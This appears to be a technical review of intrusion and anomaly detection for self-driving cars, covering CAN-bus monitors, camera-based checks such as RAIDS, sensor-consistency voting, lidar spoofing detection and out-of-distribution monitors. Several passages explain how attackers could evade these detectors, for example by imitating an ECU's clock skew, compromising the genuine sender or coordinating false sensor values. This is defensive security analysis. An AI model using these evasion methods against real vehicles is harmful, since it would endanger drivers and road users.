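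In a 2013 Honda Accord, two messages from one ECU had a clock skew of 78.4 parts per million, and two from another had 199.8. After 100 seconds, they would accumulate offsets of about 8 and 20 milliseconds. If the second ECU took over a message from the first, the line showing that message's accumulated offset over time would suddenly become steeper. CIDS measures the departure from the old line in standard deviations, subtracts an allowance of 5, and adds the remainder to a running sum, which triggers an alarm when it exceeds 5. A departure of 7 standard deviations adds 2 at each step and triggers an alarm on the third, which takes 1.2 seconds for a message sent every 20 milliseconds. The new slope also helps to identify the ECU that sent the forgery. Cho and Shin report a false alarm rate of 0.055%.

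CIDS works only for periodic messages, and an attacker may be able to imitate another ECU's clock. To copy the skew of the first Honda ECU, the second would have to change a 20-millisecond message interval by only 2.4 microseconds. The survey *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025) notes that earlier detectors assumed such imitation was impossible and describes a later "cloaking attack" as an intelligent form of masquerade.

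The attacker can also avoid the problem by compromising the ECU that normally sends the steering message. Jiang and colleagues call this a forgery attack. The attacker first studies the ECU's messages, then keeps their format and rate and changes only the values. The intervals between messages stay the same, so a timing monitor raises no alarm. Each identifier keeps its share of the traffic, so the entropy does not change. The same crystal still times the messages, so the clock fingerprint is genuine.

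### Predicting what a message should contain

A monitor that reads the contents of messages has a better chance of catching such commands. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2016 detector by Taylor, Leblanc and Japkowicz, who trained a recurrent neural network on normal traffic. The network uses information from earlier messages to predict the next one, and the monitor raises an alarm if the actual message differs too much. It could catch a steering angle that jumps from 2 to 25 degrees between two messages. But Taylor and colleagues tested it by flipping unused bits, and Jiang and colleagues object that a skilled attacker would change bits that matter.

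Newer detectors check many values together. CANet and CANShield are autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. They are trained only on normal traffic, so they should do poorly at rebuilding abnormal combinations, such as a high speedometer reading with slow wheels. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) compares these two and three other detectors on seven public data sets. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks detected and the share of normal traffic passed. Random guessing would score 50%.

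| Data set | CANet | CANShield |
|---|---|---|
| SynCAN (synthetic signals) | 91.0% | 91.5% |
| ROAD (real car on a test stand) | 69.7% | 76.2% |
| CrySyS (real car) | 66.0% | 58.8% |

Both detectors did far better on synthetic signals than on data from real cars. Koltai and colleagues suggest that SynCAN has few signals and that these behave too much alike. The team also chose the thresholds that gave the best balance of precision and recall on the data. A car needs a threshold before the attack, so its monitor would probably do worse. A simpler detector that uses only the order of identifiers scored 99.8% on the data set it was first tested on, but 55.6% on ROAD.

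Some older results may also overstate how well detectors catch masquerade attacks. *Evaluating lightweight unsupervised online IDS for masquerade attacks in CAN* (2024) notes that in popular data sets the genuine messages continue alongside the forged ones, which changes the identifier's rate and lets a simple frequency check detect the attack. *ATHENA* (2025), a paper on a detector that uses the vehicle's physical characteristics, likewise finds that researchers lacked good data until the release of ROAD. Even in ROAD, the masquerades are recordings of fabrication attacks from which the researchers later deleted the genuine messages.

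Checking content also requires knowing what the bits mean. Carmakers usually keep the file that describes the signals confidential, and Mahbub, Nehme and colleagues (2024) note in *FIVADMI* that the meanings differ between makes and models. Their monitor applies replaceable rules to the traffic and to quantities such as acceleration and coolant temperature. The limited computing power of ECUs is another obstacle, especially for neural networks.

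Research on bus data continues with *Phantom of the Masquerade* (2026), which uses a graph to represent how message identifiers interact, and *CANMentor* (2026), which combines a large and a small model to analyse message contents and arrival times. Even a more accurate model of the bus would lack information about which way the road bends. A gentle steering movement to the right produces ordinary bus messages whether the road bends right or left. The other signals on the bus do not help, because they agree with the forged angle once the car follows it.

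### RAIDS: the camera image as a check on the steering

Jiang and colleagues built RAIDS to use road context, which they define as the information a self-driving car encounters as it travels, including lane shape, traffic lights, other road users and weather. Suppose the road bends left, and the driving model would normally output a steering angle of 30 degrees to the left at 45 km/h. A steering message of 0 degrees is ordinary in itself, but it does not suit the bend.

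RAIDS receives the same camera images as the driving model at the same time and processes them with its own neural network. This network can be smaller than the driving model because it does not have to compute an exact steering angle. Its first layer slides 24 filters of 3 by 3 pixels across an image of 100 by 100 pixels, moving two pixels at a time, and produces 24 maps of 50 by 50 numbers. The second layer applies 64 filters to these maps and produces 64 maps of 25 by 25, or 40,000 numbers. Two more layers reduce these to 100 features. Training determines what each feature represents, so a feature may not correspond to anything a person would name, such as a lane line.

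A second network takes these 100 features, any numerical sensor readings such as the distance to the car ahead, and the CAN message contents. Its two linear layers classify the combination as normal or as an intrusion. In the paper's notation, the network learns a function *g*(*r*, *c*) ≈ *λ*, where *r* is the road context, *c* is the message contents, and *λ* is 1 for normal and 0 for an anomaly. The team trained both networks together, so errors in the final classification also adjusted the image filters.

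### What the tests found

The prototype used only camera images and checked only steering messages. Jiang and colleagues argue that steering is the harder case because the angle changes constantly while speed changes smoothly. They used six data sets, five recorded on real roads and one from a simulator, with 70% of each for training and the rest for testing.

The "abrupt" attacks changed the steering angles of 30% of the images, chosen at random, by a random amount up or down. The "directed" attacks changed the 15% largest and 15% smallest angles. They reversed an angle if it was above 0.3 radians in either direction, and otherwise shifted it by 0.5 to 1 radian (about 29 to 57 degrees). The largest genuine angles are about 2 radians, too much for the front wheels, so the angles are presumably those of the steering wheel.

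| Data set | Genuine angles (radians) | Shift in abrupt attacks (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| Udacity | −2.05 to 1.90 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Udacity simulator | −0.94 to 1.00 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Apollo | −0.38 to 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.5 |
| Chen 2017 | −1.99 to 0.55 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Chen 2018 | −2.01 to 0.68 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Comma.ai | −1.64 to 1.29 | 0.25 to 1 |

For comparison, the team built a detector like Taylor's, which predicts steering messages from earlier ones without the camera. RAIDS classified between 89.5% and 99.9% of cases correctly, and the detector without road context between 71.8% and 84.5%. With 30% of the angles altered, a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 70%, so a score of 71.8% is barely better than having no detector. The share of attacks missed is more informative. On Chen 2018, RAIDS missed 12.8% of the abrupt intrusions and 3.5% of the directed ones, while the other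 detector missed 65.0% and 57.5%.

The best result, 99.9%, came from directed attacks on the Apollo data, which were easy to detect. Genuine angles there lie between −0.38 and 0.21 radians. Shifting a small angle by at least 0.5, or reversing one below −0.3, almost always produces a value outside that range. A fixed limit on the steering angle would have caught nearly all of these forgeries without a camera. The detector without road context reached only 84.5% on this test, which suggests it was a weak baseline.

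RAIDS did worst on the abrupt attacks in the Comma.ai recordings, although the forged shifts there were the largest. How hard an attack was to detect therefore depended on the recordings as well as on the size of the shift.

All the forged angles followed simple rules. A classifier that learns from labelled examples needs both genuine and forged ones, so the training data presumably contained forgeries made by the same rules as those in the test. The team did not test smaller shifts or angles that increase slowly over several seconds, both of which an attacker could use. They also do not say whether they split the training and test data by drive or by image. Splitting by image could put nearly identical neighbouring frames in both sets, which would raise the scores.

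The recordings are also limited because the car in them never obeyed the forged messages. After a false right turn, the next image still shows the road from the correct lane position. In a real attack, the car would turn, the view would change, and the driving model would try to correct the error. Only a test in a simulator or on a track could show whether this makes the attack easier or harder to detect.

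RAIDS ran on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. Its average response time was at most 0.40 seconds on every data set, and its longest response took 0.66 seconds. If the steering message arrives every 20 milliseconds, 20 messages pass during a 0.40-second check. In the previous section's example, a forged command turns the front wheels by 2 degrees while the car travels at 15 m/s. This would move the car sideways by roughly 20 centimetres in 0.40 seconds and 60 centimetres in 0.66 seconds. Jiang and colleagues point out that a faster computer would shorten the delay.

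In a test with directed attacks on Comma.ai recordings, darkness reduced accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Missed intrusions rose by 4.6 points and false alarms by 2.7. With one check every 0.40 seconds, the increase in false alarms would mean about one extra every 15 seconds when there is no attack. The detector without road context was hardly affected, because it does not use the camera.

### Three premises

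RAIDS relies on three assumptions: a computer driver responds consistently to the road, the driving model is intact, and the monitor receives an accurate picture of the scene. If all three hold, a steering message that does not fit the picture points to a problem between the driving model and the bus. The cause may not be an attack, since a faulty ECU can also send a wrong angle.

Jiang and colleagues support the regularity premise with the example of a stop sign. One human driver slows down early and another brakes late, while a computer driver slows down steadily every time. They conclude that a monitor based on road context would be impractical for cars with human drivers. The contrast is plausible, but their experiments do not test it. They do not say whether people or computers drove the recorded cars, and data sets of this kind usually record people because engineers use them to train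 driving models. If people drove, the results suggest that human steering is regular enough for the check to work, and the claimed advantage of computer drivers remains unproven.

A self-driving car can also have good reasons to steer differently in the same place. At a fork, the correct angle depends on the destination, which the image does not show. Behind a slow lorry, the planner may choose to stay or to overtake. A monitor that uses one image and no route must either accept both choices, which lets an attacker pick the wrong one, or raise false alarms. Giving the monitor the planned route and manoeuvre would help, but it would then also depend on the planner.

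The assumption that the driving model is intact matters less than it first appears, because RAIDS has its own network for the image and could also flag an unsuitable command from an altered model. However, the alarm would identify the wrong source, and RAIDS sends its alarms to the driving model, which is little use if an attacker controls it. Separately, if engineers train the monitor on the driving model's own commands, the monitor will learn any consistent error in them as normal behaviour.

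The most serious problem is a falsified camera image. Suppose an attacker projects left-bending lane lines onto a straight road. The driving model outputs a left turn, and the steering message carries that command unchanged. RAIDS extracts the features of a left bend from the same image, finds that the message matches them, and raises no alarm. The physics monitor raises no alarm either, and the car leaves its lane.

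Whether RAIDS can detect an attack depends on where the attacker acts. If someone alters the image on its way to the driving model but RAIDS receives the original, the command will not match the scene and RAIDS can raise an alarm. A separate camera for the monitor would protect against that kind of tampering, but not against lane lines projected onto the road, which both cameras would record. Detecting those would require evidence from a map or another sensor. A sticker designed to mislead one particular driving model might not fool the monitor's smaller network, and the disagreement could then reveal the attack. Jiang and colleagues did not test any of these cases and refer readers to other studies for attacks on driving models.

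### Comparing the planned command with the sent one

A detector can catch some forged messages without any judgement about the road. *Guardauto* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a protection system for Autoware, an open-source driving program. The system records the messages on the CAN bus and compares them with the commands that Autoware issued. If Autoware requested steering of 2 degrees to the left and the bus carries 5 degrees to the right, something has changed the command on the way.

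This comparison needs no training data, and it works in the dark and at a fork in the road. In principle it can also detect a forged shift of half a degree, which RAIDS would probably accept. Guardauto adds rules that limit how often an identifier may appear in a time window and how far its count may exceed that of a related identifier. It then uses a vote over several successive windows to decide whether the traffic is suspicious.

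The comparison assumes that Autoware's commands are correct, so it would miss malware that alters the planner, because the planned and sent commands would still agree. RAIDS could catch that attack if the resulting steering angle does not suit the road. Guardauto reduces the risk by running the parts of Autoware in separate containers and virtual machines, but it assumes that the host system is trustworthy. Neither the comparison nor RAIDS would detect a compromised steering ECU that receives the right request but turns the wheels differently. A physics monitor could detect that from the car's motion.

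No direct evidence shows how well Guardauto's comparison works. Cheng and colleagues tested the system against an attack that used up the localization software's memory, a crash of the fusion software, and simulated failures in several components at once, but they did not report a test with forged CAN messages. The comparison is simple enough that it should work, but timing could cause false alarms, for example if a command changes just before the message is sent.

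### Detecting abnormal driving decisions

In *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025) present TRAP, a later detector that judges a whole stretch of driving instead of one message. They describe abnormal driving as a high-level consequence of attacks on the CAN bus. A detector that looks for abnormal driving can work without information about how the attacker got in, but it can only react once the car has started to behave oddly.

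TRAP first learns a score for good driving. It adds different amounts of noise to a skilled simulated driver, ranks the resulting drives from worst to best, and trains a network to give better drives a higher total score. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a driver's goals from its behaviour. TRAP then labels drives that end in a crash or off the road, and makes several shorter versions of each drive by cutting random lengths from the end. A classifier trained on these shortened drives has to find signs of trouble before the crash. Its inputs are the simulated lidar and lane readings, the driver's actions and the learned score.

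In tests on more than 14,000 drives in the simulator MetaDrive, TRAP reached a recall of 0.902 and a precision of 0.754. A recurrent network trained on the same crash labels had a higher precision, 0.925, but a recall of only 0.508.

These figures and the reported accuracy of 0.828 imply that about 44% of the test drives were abnormal and that TRAP flagged about 23% of the normal ones. If only 1% of drives were abnormal and TRAP's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

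The labels for abnormal driving came from rules, as did the forged angles for RAIDS. The rules cover zigzagging, sudden braking, sharp turns, frequent lane changes and tailgating. The braking rule looks only at deceleration, so it would label an emergency stop for a pedestrian abnormal even though stopping is the right decision. The image that RAIDS uses would show the pedestrian.

The two sets of results are therefore not comparable. RAIDS was tested on individual steering messages, mostly from real roads, with forged values that the car never obeyed. Bastola and colleagues tested TRAP on complete simulated drives in which the car carried out its actions, but they included no intrusions. A direct comparison would need to test both systems on the same forged messages in a simulation where the car responds to them.

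Bastola and colleagues also added eight kinds of noise to the lidar readings, including imitations of rain, fog and failed beams. The combined score for precision and recall stayed between 0.80 and 0.88, and it sometimes rose as the noise increased. The team calls this unusual and suggests that noise can make abnormal drives easier to separate. It may also mean that the simulated noise is a poor substitute for bad weather. Random noise also differs from a ghost car deliberately added to the lidar data. TRAP and the simulated driver use the same readings, so a convincing ghost could make an unnecessary stop look sensible.

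## Sensors that contradict one another

If an attacker adds a ghost car to the lidar data, a camera pointed at the same stretch of road still shows an empty lane. To detect this contradiction, the car needs redundancy, which means more than one way to obtain the same information. A monitor can then check the results for consistency, meaning whether they agree to within their normal error. The residual tests on the yaw rate were also consistency checks, in which an equation supplied the second estimate.

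### Detecting a disagreement and identifying the faulty sensor

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, distinguish fault detection, which decides whether anything is wrong, from fault identification, which decides what is wrong. Detection may be enough to justify slowing down, but the car also needs identification to keep driving on the remaining sensors.

Suppose *n* sensors measure the speed of a car travelling at 20 m/s. A correct sensor reads 20 m/s, give or take a small error, but an attacker can make an attacked sensor read anything. If at least one sensor is correct and an attacked one reads 12 m/s, the readings differ and the monitor detects a problem. To avoid detection, the attacker must control all *n* sensors or keep the false values within the normal error.

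Identifying the wrong sensor is harder than detecting a disagreement. If two speed sensors read 20 and 12 m/s, either could be wrong, and the readings give no reason to suspect one more than the other. If three sensors read 20, 20 and 12, a majority vote rejects the third, which is correct if only one sensor is wrong. But an attacker who controls two sensors can set both to 12, and the vote then rejects the only correct one. The readings would be the same if the car were travelling at 12 m/s and one sensor were broken, so no method that uses only the readings can distinguish the two cases. Identifying *f* wrong sensors by vote takes at least 2*f* + 1 sensors, so five sensors are enough to identify two wrong ones but not three that agree.

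| Sensors | Most wrong sensors with detection still certain | Most wrong sensors a vote can always identify |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

The last column shows a worst case, in which the wrong sensors agree with one another. Accidental faults rarely produce matching values. If three of five sensors broke and read 3, 12 and 31, the other two would still stand out because both read 20. An attacker can coordinate the false values, so the worst case matters more for intrusions than for faults.

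### Giving a suspect sensor less weight

A monitor does not have to discard a sensor completely. Bezzo, Weimer and colleagues (2014), in *Attack Resilient State Estimation for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, estimate a ground robot's speed from wheel encoders (which count wheel rotations), an IMU and a satellite receiver. They assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. Their Kalman filter adds a penalty *d* to the noise variance of each sensor and updates it at every step:

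*d* = max(0, *d*ₚᵣₑᵥ + *η* (*r*² / *σ*² − 1))

Here *r* is the residual, *σ*² is its expected variance, and *η* sets how fast the penalty changes. In normal driving, *r*² / *σ*² averages 1, so the penalty stays small.

For example, suppose the predicted speed is 15 m/s, *σ*² is 0.25 and *η* is 0.1. If the satellite receiver reads 12 m/s, the ratio is 9 / 0.25 = 36 and the penalty rises to 3.5. The total variance grows from 0.25 to 3.75, so the filter gives the reading a fifteenth of its former weight. A wheel encoder that reads 15.1 m/s gets no penalty. After the attack, the penalty falls by at most 0.1 per step, so the receiver needs at least 35 steps to regain its full weight.

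The team demonstrated the method outdoors on two ground robots. Its advantage over a strict vote is that a sensor only a little noisier than usual still contributes. The assumption about the majority needs care on a car. If engineers counted each of the four wheel-speed sensors as a separate source, ice could make most of the sources wrong at once by causing all four wheels to slip together.

### Diagnostic graphs

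Obstacles are harder to compare than speeds, because each sensor produces a list of objects with positions and classes. Antonante and colleagues organise such comparisons in a diagnostic graph, which links each of these tests to the faults that could make it fail. The monitor runs all the tests and infers the faults from the pattern of passes and failures, which they call a syndrome.

Suppose one test compares the camera's obstacles with the lidar's, another compares the camera's obstacles with the fused list, and both fail. A faulty camera detector would explain both failures, and so would a faulty lidar detector together with faulty fusion software. The simplest version of the method looks for the smallest set of faults that fits the syndrome, so it selects the camera detector.

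Real comparisons can pass when two parts are wrong in the same way, whereas an ideal test would fail whenever any part it covers is faulty. When each test compares two possible faults and has this weakness, the voting bound applies again. With *N* possible faults in the graph, the monitor can always identify up to *κ* simultaneous faults if *κ* is at most (*N* − 1)/2, every fault appears in at least *κ* tests, and the tests connect the faults widely enough. Three sensors with a test for every pair give *κ* = 1, as in the table above.

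Real tests sometimes fail by mistake, so another version of the method uses probabilities. Each fault has a probability of making a test fail, for example 0.9, and each working part has a small probability of causing a false alarm, for example 0.05. A test of two parts then passes with a probability of about 0.90 if both work (0.95 × 0.95), 0.095 if one is faulty (0.1 × 0.95) and 0.01 if both are (0.1 × 0.1). A factor graph is a network that multiplies these probabilities across all the tests, together with the prior probability of each fault, to find the most likely combination of faults. The formula treats two faulty parts as easier to detect than one, but they are harder to detect when both are wrong in the same way.

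Antonante and colleagues tested these methods in a driving simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving program. They monitored the obstacle detectors for camera, lidar and radar, and the fusion software, each of which produces a list of obstacles. The monitor tested each of the six pairs of lists for three kinds of error: a missed or ghost object, a position off by more than 2.5 metres, and a wrong class. It ran these 18 tests every 0.3 seconds. The scenarios included an overturned truck, two turkeys on the road and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, at various times of day and in rain and fog.

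They compared the factor graph with two simple rules. One treats every part covered by a failed test as faulty. The other treats only the least reliable of those parts as faulty, using a fixed order in which radar is the most reliable, followed by fusion, lidar and camera.

| Method | Accuracy at identifying faults | Accuracy for the obstacle lists only | Accuracy at detecting any fault |
|---|---|---|---|
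| Factor graph | 93.30% | 96.72% | 76.67% |
| Least reliable part is faulty | 92.39% | 94.65% | 89.09% |
| All parts in a failed test are faulty | 84.85% | 89.09% | 89.09% |

The factor graph was best at identification but worse than both simple rules at detection, because it sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. A car could therefore raise a warning whenever any test fails and use the factor graph to look for the cause. The factor graph took less than a millisecond on average, so running both would add little computing time.

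The identification accuracy scores are misleadingly high because most of the possible faults were absent. For the obstacle lists, the factor graph had a precision of 85.22% and a recall of 67.12%. These figures and the accuracy imply that the 165 test samples contained 146 faults among 1,980 possible ones, and that the factor graph found 98 of them. A monitor that never reported a fault would have had an accuracy of 92.6%, higher than that of the rule that treats every part as faulty.

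Half of the 18 tests compare a sensor's obstacles with the fused list, which the software computes from those same obstacles, so the tests provide less evidence than 18 independent ones would. The faults were also accidental. The factor graph learns from training data how often each part fails, but an attacker could target the part that failed least often in that data.

An extra scenario with a deer crossing the road shows both the benefit and the limit of comparing sensors. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, so the test between them failed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. As the deer came closer, it left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar detector also missed it, so the camera and lidar results matched, and the alarm stopped until the deer was back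 in the radar's view. In ten further runs under different light and weather, the monitor raised no false alarms, and the first alarm came on average 7.54 seconds before the collision.

### Occlusion and point density in a lidar scan

A monitor can also look for contradictions within a single lidar scan, because a solid object affects the laser beams around it in predictable ways. For example, the number of points on an object falls with the square of its distance. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high gets about 1,100 points at 10 metres and about 70 at 40 metres. If an attacker adds 70 points in the shape of a car at 10 metres, the fake car has about as many points as a real one at 40 metres, which contradicts its apparent distance.

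A real car that is mostly hidden behind a van returns few points, so sparseness alone does not prove that an object is fake. But the van would also appear in the scan, in front of the car. A car 10 metres away that returns few points with nothing in front of it is suspicious.

Occlusion provides another check, because a solid car blocks the beams that hit it and leaves a shadow without points behind it. The ghost stops only the 70 forged beams. The other thousand or so continue to the road surface or to whatever stands behind, and their points lie where the shadow should be. *Shadow-Catcher* (2021) detects ghost objects by examining these shadows. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) used occlusion patterns to detect spoofed cars and reported that this cut the average success rate of its own attack from about 80% to 5.5%.

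Such checks need some tolerance because beams pass through the windows of real cars, and spray or exhaust can return points without blocking the beams that pass through it. An attacker who could forge more points would create a denser ghost with a more convincing shadow. The checks are therefore strongest against attackers with limited equipment, and they need no second sensor.

### Consistency over time

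An object's label should also stay consistent from one moment to the next. Antonante and colleagues cite a rule from earlier work as an example: if the software classifies an object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it should still classify it as a cyclist with a probability above 0.6 in each of the next five frames. This rule catches a label that flickers but misses an attack that makes the camera's software label a car as a person in every frame.

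*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's track, the path it follows over time, fits its reported class. Perception software traditionally predicts class and track separately, so an attack that changes the class may leave the track unchanged. PercepGuard learns from labelled tracks how each class of road user moves.

An object's track can reveal that its label is wrong. If a self-driving car travels at 15 m/s towards a person standing 30 metres ahead, the distance halves after one second, so the box around the person in the image doubles in width. If the object is really a car driving ahead at the same speed, the box stays the same size, which for a person would mean running at 54 km/h.

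PercepGuard detected 96% of attacks on average in real-world tests, in which the team displayed misleading patterns on screens or projected them. Reifschneider (2026) points out in *When appearance and motion disagree* that PercepGuard takes both the class and the motion from the camera, so an attack on the camera could falsify both.

Reifschneider applies the same idea to boats that approach a port. A camera identifies the type of vessel and radar measures its motion, so an attacker has to make the boat move like the type it imitates. In tests that used recorded ship tracks in place of radar, the false alarm rate was 4.9% overall and 12.3% for recreational boats. On roads, false alarms may likewise be more common for cyclists and scooter riders, who probably move less predictably than lorries.

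*VOGUES* (2024) instead reconstructs an object's parts and uses a recurrent network to check that they behave consistently over time. It reports an average detection rate of 96.78% and a false positive rate of 3.29%. If the false positive rate applied to every tracked object, a car that passed 300 objects in an hour would raise about ten false alarms. Attackers who adapted to the check needed changes 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on tracking software.

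*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares the objects in a lidar scan with those expected from motion. A real car does not appear ten metres ahead if the previous scans showed an empty road there. The prototype detected spoofed cars with a success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%. It ran 41 times a second, which is fast enough for a lidar that produces 10 or 20 scans a second. The paper leaves smaller objects for future work. A spoofed car that starts far away and approaches at a plausible speed is likely to be harder to detect, because each new position fits the one before.

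### A blinded depth camera

In *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Abrar and Hariri (2023) set out to build a monitor that would work without redundant sensors or help from other vehicles. They used a model car 39 centimetres long that brakes for obstacles with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in its view. They recorded the obstacle distance, speed, steering angle, yaw rate and throttle as the car drove, and attacked the camera by blinding it with a wide laser beam. These signals are related. If a car drives towards a wall at 1 m/s, for example, the distance should shrink by a metre every second. They trained classifiers to distinguish normal from attacked driving on 88,976 labelled samples, about half of them from attacks.

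The best of seven classifiers was a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), with a recall of 0.894 and a precision of 0.801. In a balanced data set, this corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 22%. In a separate experiment to choose the threshold, a random forest missed none of 13,902 attack samples and misclassified 155 of 3,893 normal ones (4%).

The two results are hard to reconcile. The team's test method, as described, should keep the proportions equal in every part of the data, with about 8,800 attack samples in each. But the part used to choose the threshold has 13,902, or 78%. The results from all the data are safer to rely on, and a false alarm rate of 22% is far too high for a car in traffic. Tsai and colleagues' 2026 chapter on resilient vehicle design repeats both sets of figures without resolving the difference.

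The classifiers also trained on examples of the laser attack they later had to detect, so the experiment does not show how they would respond to another kind of attack. Directly comparing the depth camera's distances with those from the model car's lidar might have revealed the blinding with less effort, but the team aimed to do without redundant sensors.

### Other vehicles and roadside units

Other road users can supply redundant measurements that the car lacks. Suppose car A follows car B, and A's radar measures a gap of 25 metres. Both cars broadcast their satellite positions. If a spoofer shifts A's position 30 metres to the side, the reported positions are 39 metres apart, which contradicts the radar. The comparison does not show whether A's position, B's position or the radar is wrong. A third car, or a roadside unit whose exact position is known, could settle that by vote.

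The check can work even if the spoofer reaches both cars. Signals from a single transmitter arrive at every receiver with the same relative timing, so all the receivers in range compute roughly the same position. A and B would then appear to be in the same place, while the radar measures a gap of 25 metres between them.

Tsai and colleagues object that the approach fails when no other vehicle is within communication range. They cite two methods for detecting GPS spoofing, by Milaat and Liu (2018) and by Oligeri and colleagues (2022), but test neither. They also list forged and replayed messages between vehicles as threats. Digital signatures can show which vehicle sent a message, but a vehicle with a spoofed receiver would sign its false position too. An attacker who obtained several valid identities could imitate a majority of cars with one transmitter. Messages from other vehicles therefore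 seem more useful as a reason to check further than as a decisive vote.

### Is sensor fusion a defence?

An attacker can mislead a car that fuses several sensors without fooling most of them, although many engineers assumed otherwise. Fusion software produces one best estimate and usually gives the most weight to the most accurate source. Suppose the satellite position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and a position from matching lidar data to a map has one of 1 metre. The usual weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, and a false satellite shift of 2 metres moves the fused position by 1.6 metres. A monitor that compared the two sources might not raise an alarm, because their normal difference has a standard deviation of about 1.1 metres and a gap of 2 metres is not unusual.

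Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found in *Drift with Devil* that false satellite signals alone could make a production-grade localiser misplace a car badly enough to send it off the road or into oncoming traffic, even though the localiser fused those signals with lidar and IMU data. Reifschneider cites perception research in which a fused decision failed although only one sensor was under attack and the others were correct. Abrar and Hariri say that fusion of camera and lidar data is very accurate without an attacker but performs poorly when an attacker targets several sensors.

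Fusion and redundancy also offer little protection when sensors share a weakness. If a car drives west in the evening, its two forward cameras both face the low sun, and both may miss a grey lorry ahead. Suppose, with invented figures, that low sun affects 2% of driving time, and that each camera misses 30% of objects during that time and 0.4% otherwise, or about 1% overall. If the cameras failed independently, both would miss the same object about once in 10,000 cases. Because the sun affects both, this happens about 18 times in 10,000, almost always in low sun. In those conditions, 9% of objects are missed by both cameras, and a test that compares the cameras finds no disagreement.

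Adding a radar lets the monitor detect a conflict, because the radar detects the lorry and the two cameras do not. But a vote among the three sensors would identify the radar as faulty, because the cameras agree. The voting bound holds only if the sensors fail for separate reasons, so the monitor should count the two cameras as one source in low sun. With one vote for the cameras and one for the radar, it can still detect the conflict but cannot tell which source is wrong.

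Tsai and colleagues recommend using different types of sensors and algorithms to make shared failures less likely. They note that extra sensors of the same type help against random attacks but not against an attacker who knows how that type works. Different types can still fail together, as the camera and lidar did with the deer. Two classifiers trained on similar images can also fail together, because they may give an unusual object the same wrong label.

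## The driving model's own state as a warning: unfamiliar inputs and attention maps

A car can be in danger even when all its sensors agree, because the driving model may never have learned to handle the scene they record. For example, a model trained only on sunny days may steer poorly in a snowstorm, even though the camera and lidar work correctly, the steering messages are genuine and the car turns as the bicycle model predicts. A monitor can check for this problem by measuring how much a new image differs from the training images, or by examining the driving model itself, for instance which parts of the image influence the steering angle.

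### Reconstruction error

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) presents SelfOracle, a monitor for driving models that keep a car in its lane. These models learn from camera images paired with a human driver's steering angles. It is hard to call any single angle wrong, because nobody knows the best angle for a new scene, so SelfOracle is meant to predict only collisions and departures from the road.

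SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, as CANet and CANShield do, but trains it on camera images from normal driving instead of bus messages, so it should rebuild unfamiliar scenes badly. The score is the reconstruction error:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = (1 / *WHC*) · Σ (*x* − *x′*)²

Here *x* is the image, *x′* is the rebuilt image, *W* and *H* are the width and height in pixels, and *C* is the number of colour channels. The sum covers every pixel in every channel.

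The score measures how unusual the whole picture looks, counting every pixel equally whether it shows sky or road. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and snowflakes cover 5% of the image. If the rebuilt image is wrong by 0.6 at each of those pixels, they add 0.05 × 0.6² = 0.018 to the score. A sticker on a road sign that covers 0.2% of the image adds only 0.0007 if its pixels are equally wrong, although it may affect the driving model far more than the snow.

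Stocco and Calzana set the threshold by assuming that the errors of individual pixels are roughly normally distributed. The sum of their squares then roughly follows a Gamma distribution, a lopsided curve over positive numbers. They fit this distribution to the errors from normal driving and choose the threshold that an error drawn from it would exceed with an acceptable probability, such as one in 1,000.

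SelfOracle was tested in a driving simulator made by Udacity, an online education company, with night, rain and snow added. In 72 simulations it predicted 77% of the collisions and road departures, up to six seconds in advance, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal driving. Darkness and heavy snow suit SelfOracle's score, which averages over all pixels, because they change most of the image.

A simulator's image distortions can also help such a monitor. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a paper on checking whether a driving model's reasoning matches its planned path, includes SelfOracle for comparison and uses a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recordings of real drives. The simulator's images are clean along the recorded path and distorted away from it, so when the car leaves the path, the reconstruction error rises and SelfOracle raises an alarm. A real camera would not produce these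 distortions, so SelfOracle might miss the same departure on a real road.

### Conformal p-values

The Gamma threshold gives the intended false alarm rate only if the errors follow a Gamma distribution. Conformal anomaly detection avoids this assumption by comparing each new score with a stored list of scores from normal driving.

Suppose engineers set aside 999 images of normal driving that the autoencoder did not train on, and store their reconstruction errors as calibration scores. A new image arrives during a drive, and 9 of the 999 stored scores are at least as high as the new one. The p-value is

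*p* = (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 10 / 1000 = 0.01

The extra 1 in each place counts the new image itself. If the new image comes from the same source as the stored ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. At most 1% of normal images therefore get a p-value of 0.01 or less, however the scores are distributed. With an alarm threshold of 0.05, the monitor would raise an alarm for this image.

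*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists three possible reasons for a small p-value: the image may be a rare example of the familiar kind, it may be out-of-distribution, or the training examples may not have been independent samples from one distribution. An attack or a tunnel could cause an out-of-distribution input. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean there is a 99% probability that something is wrong.

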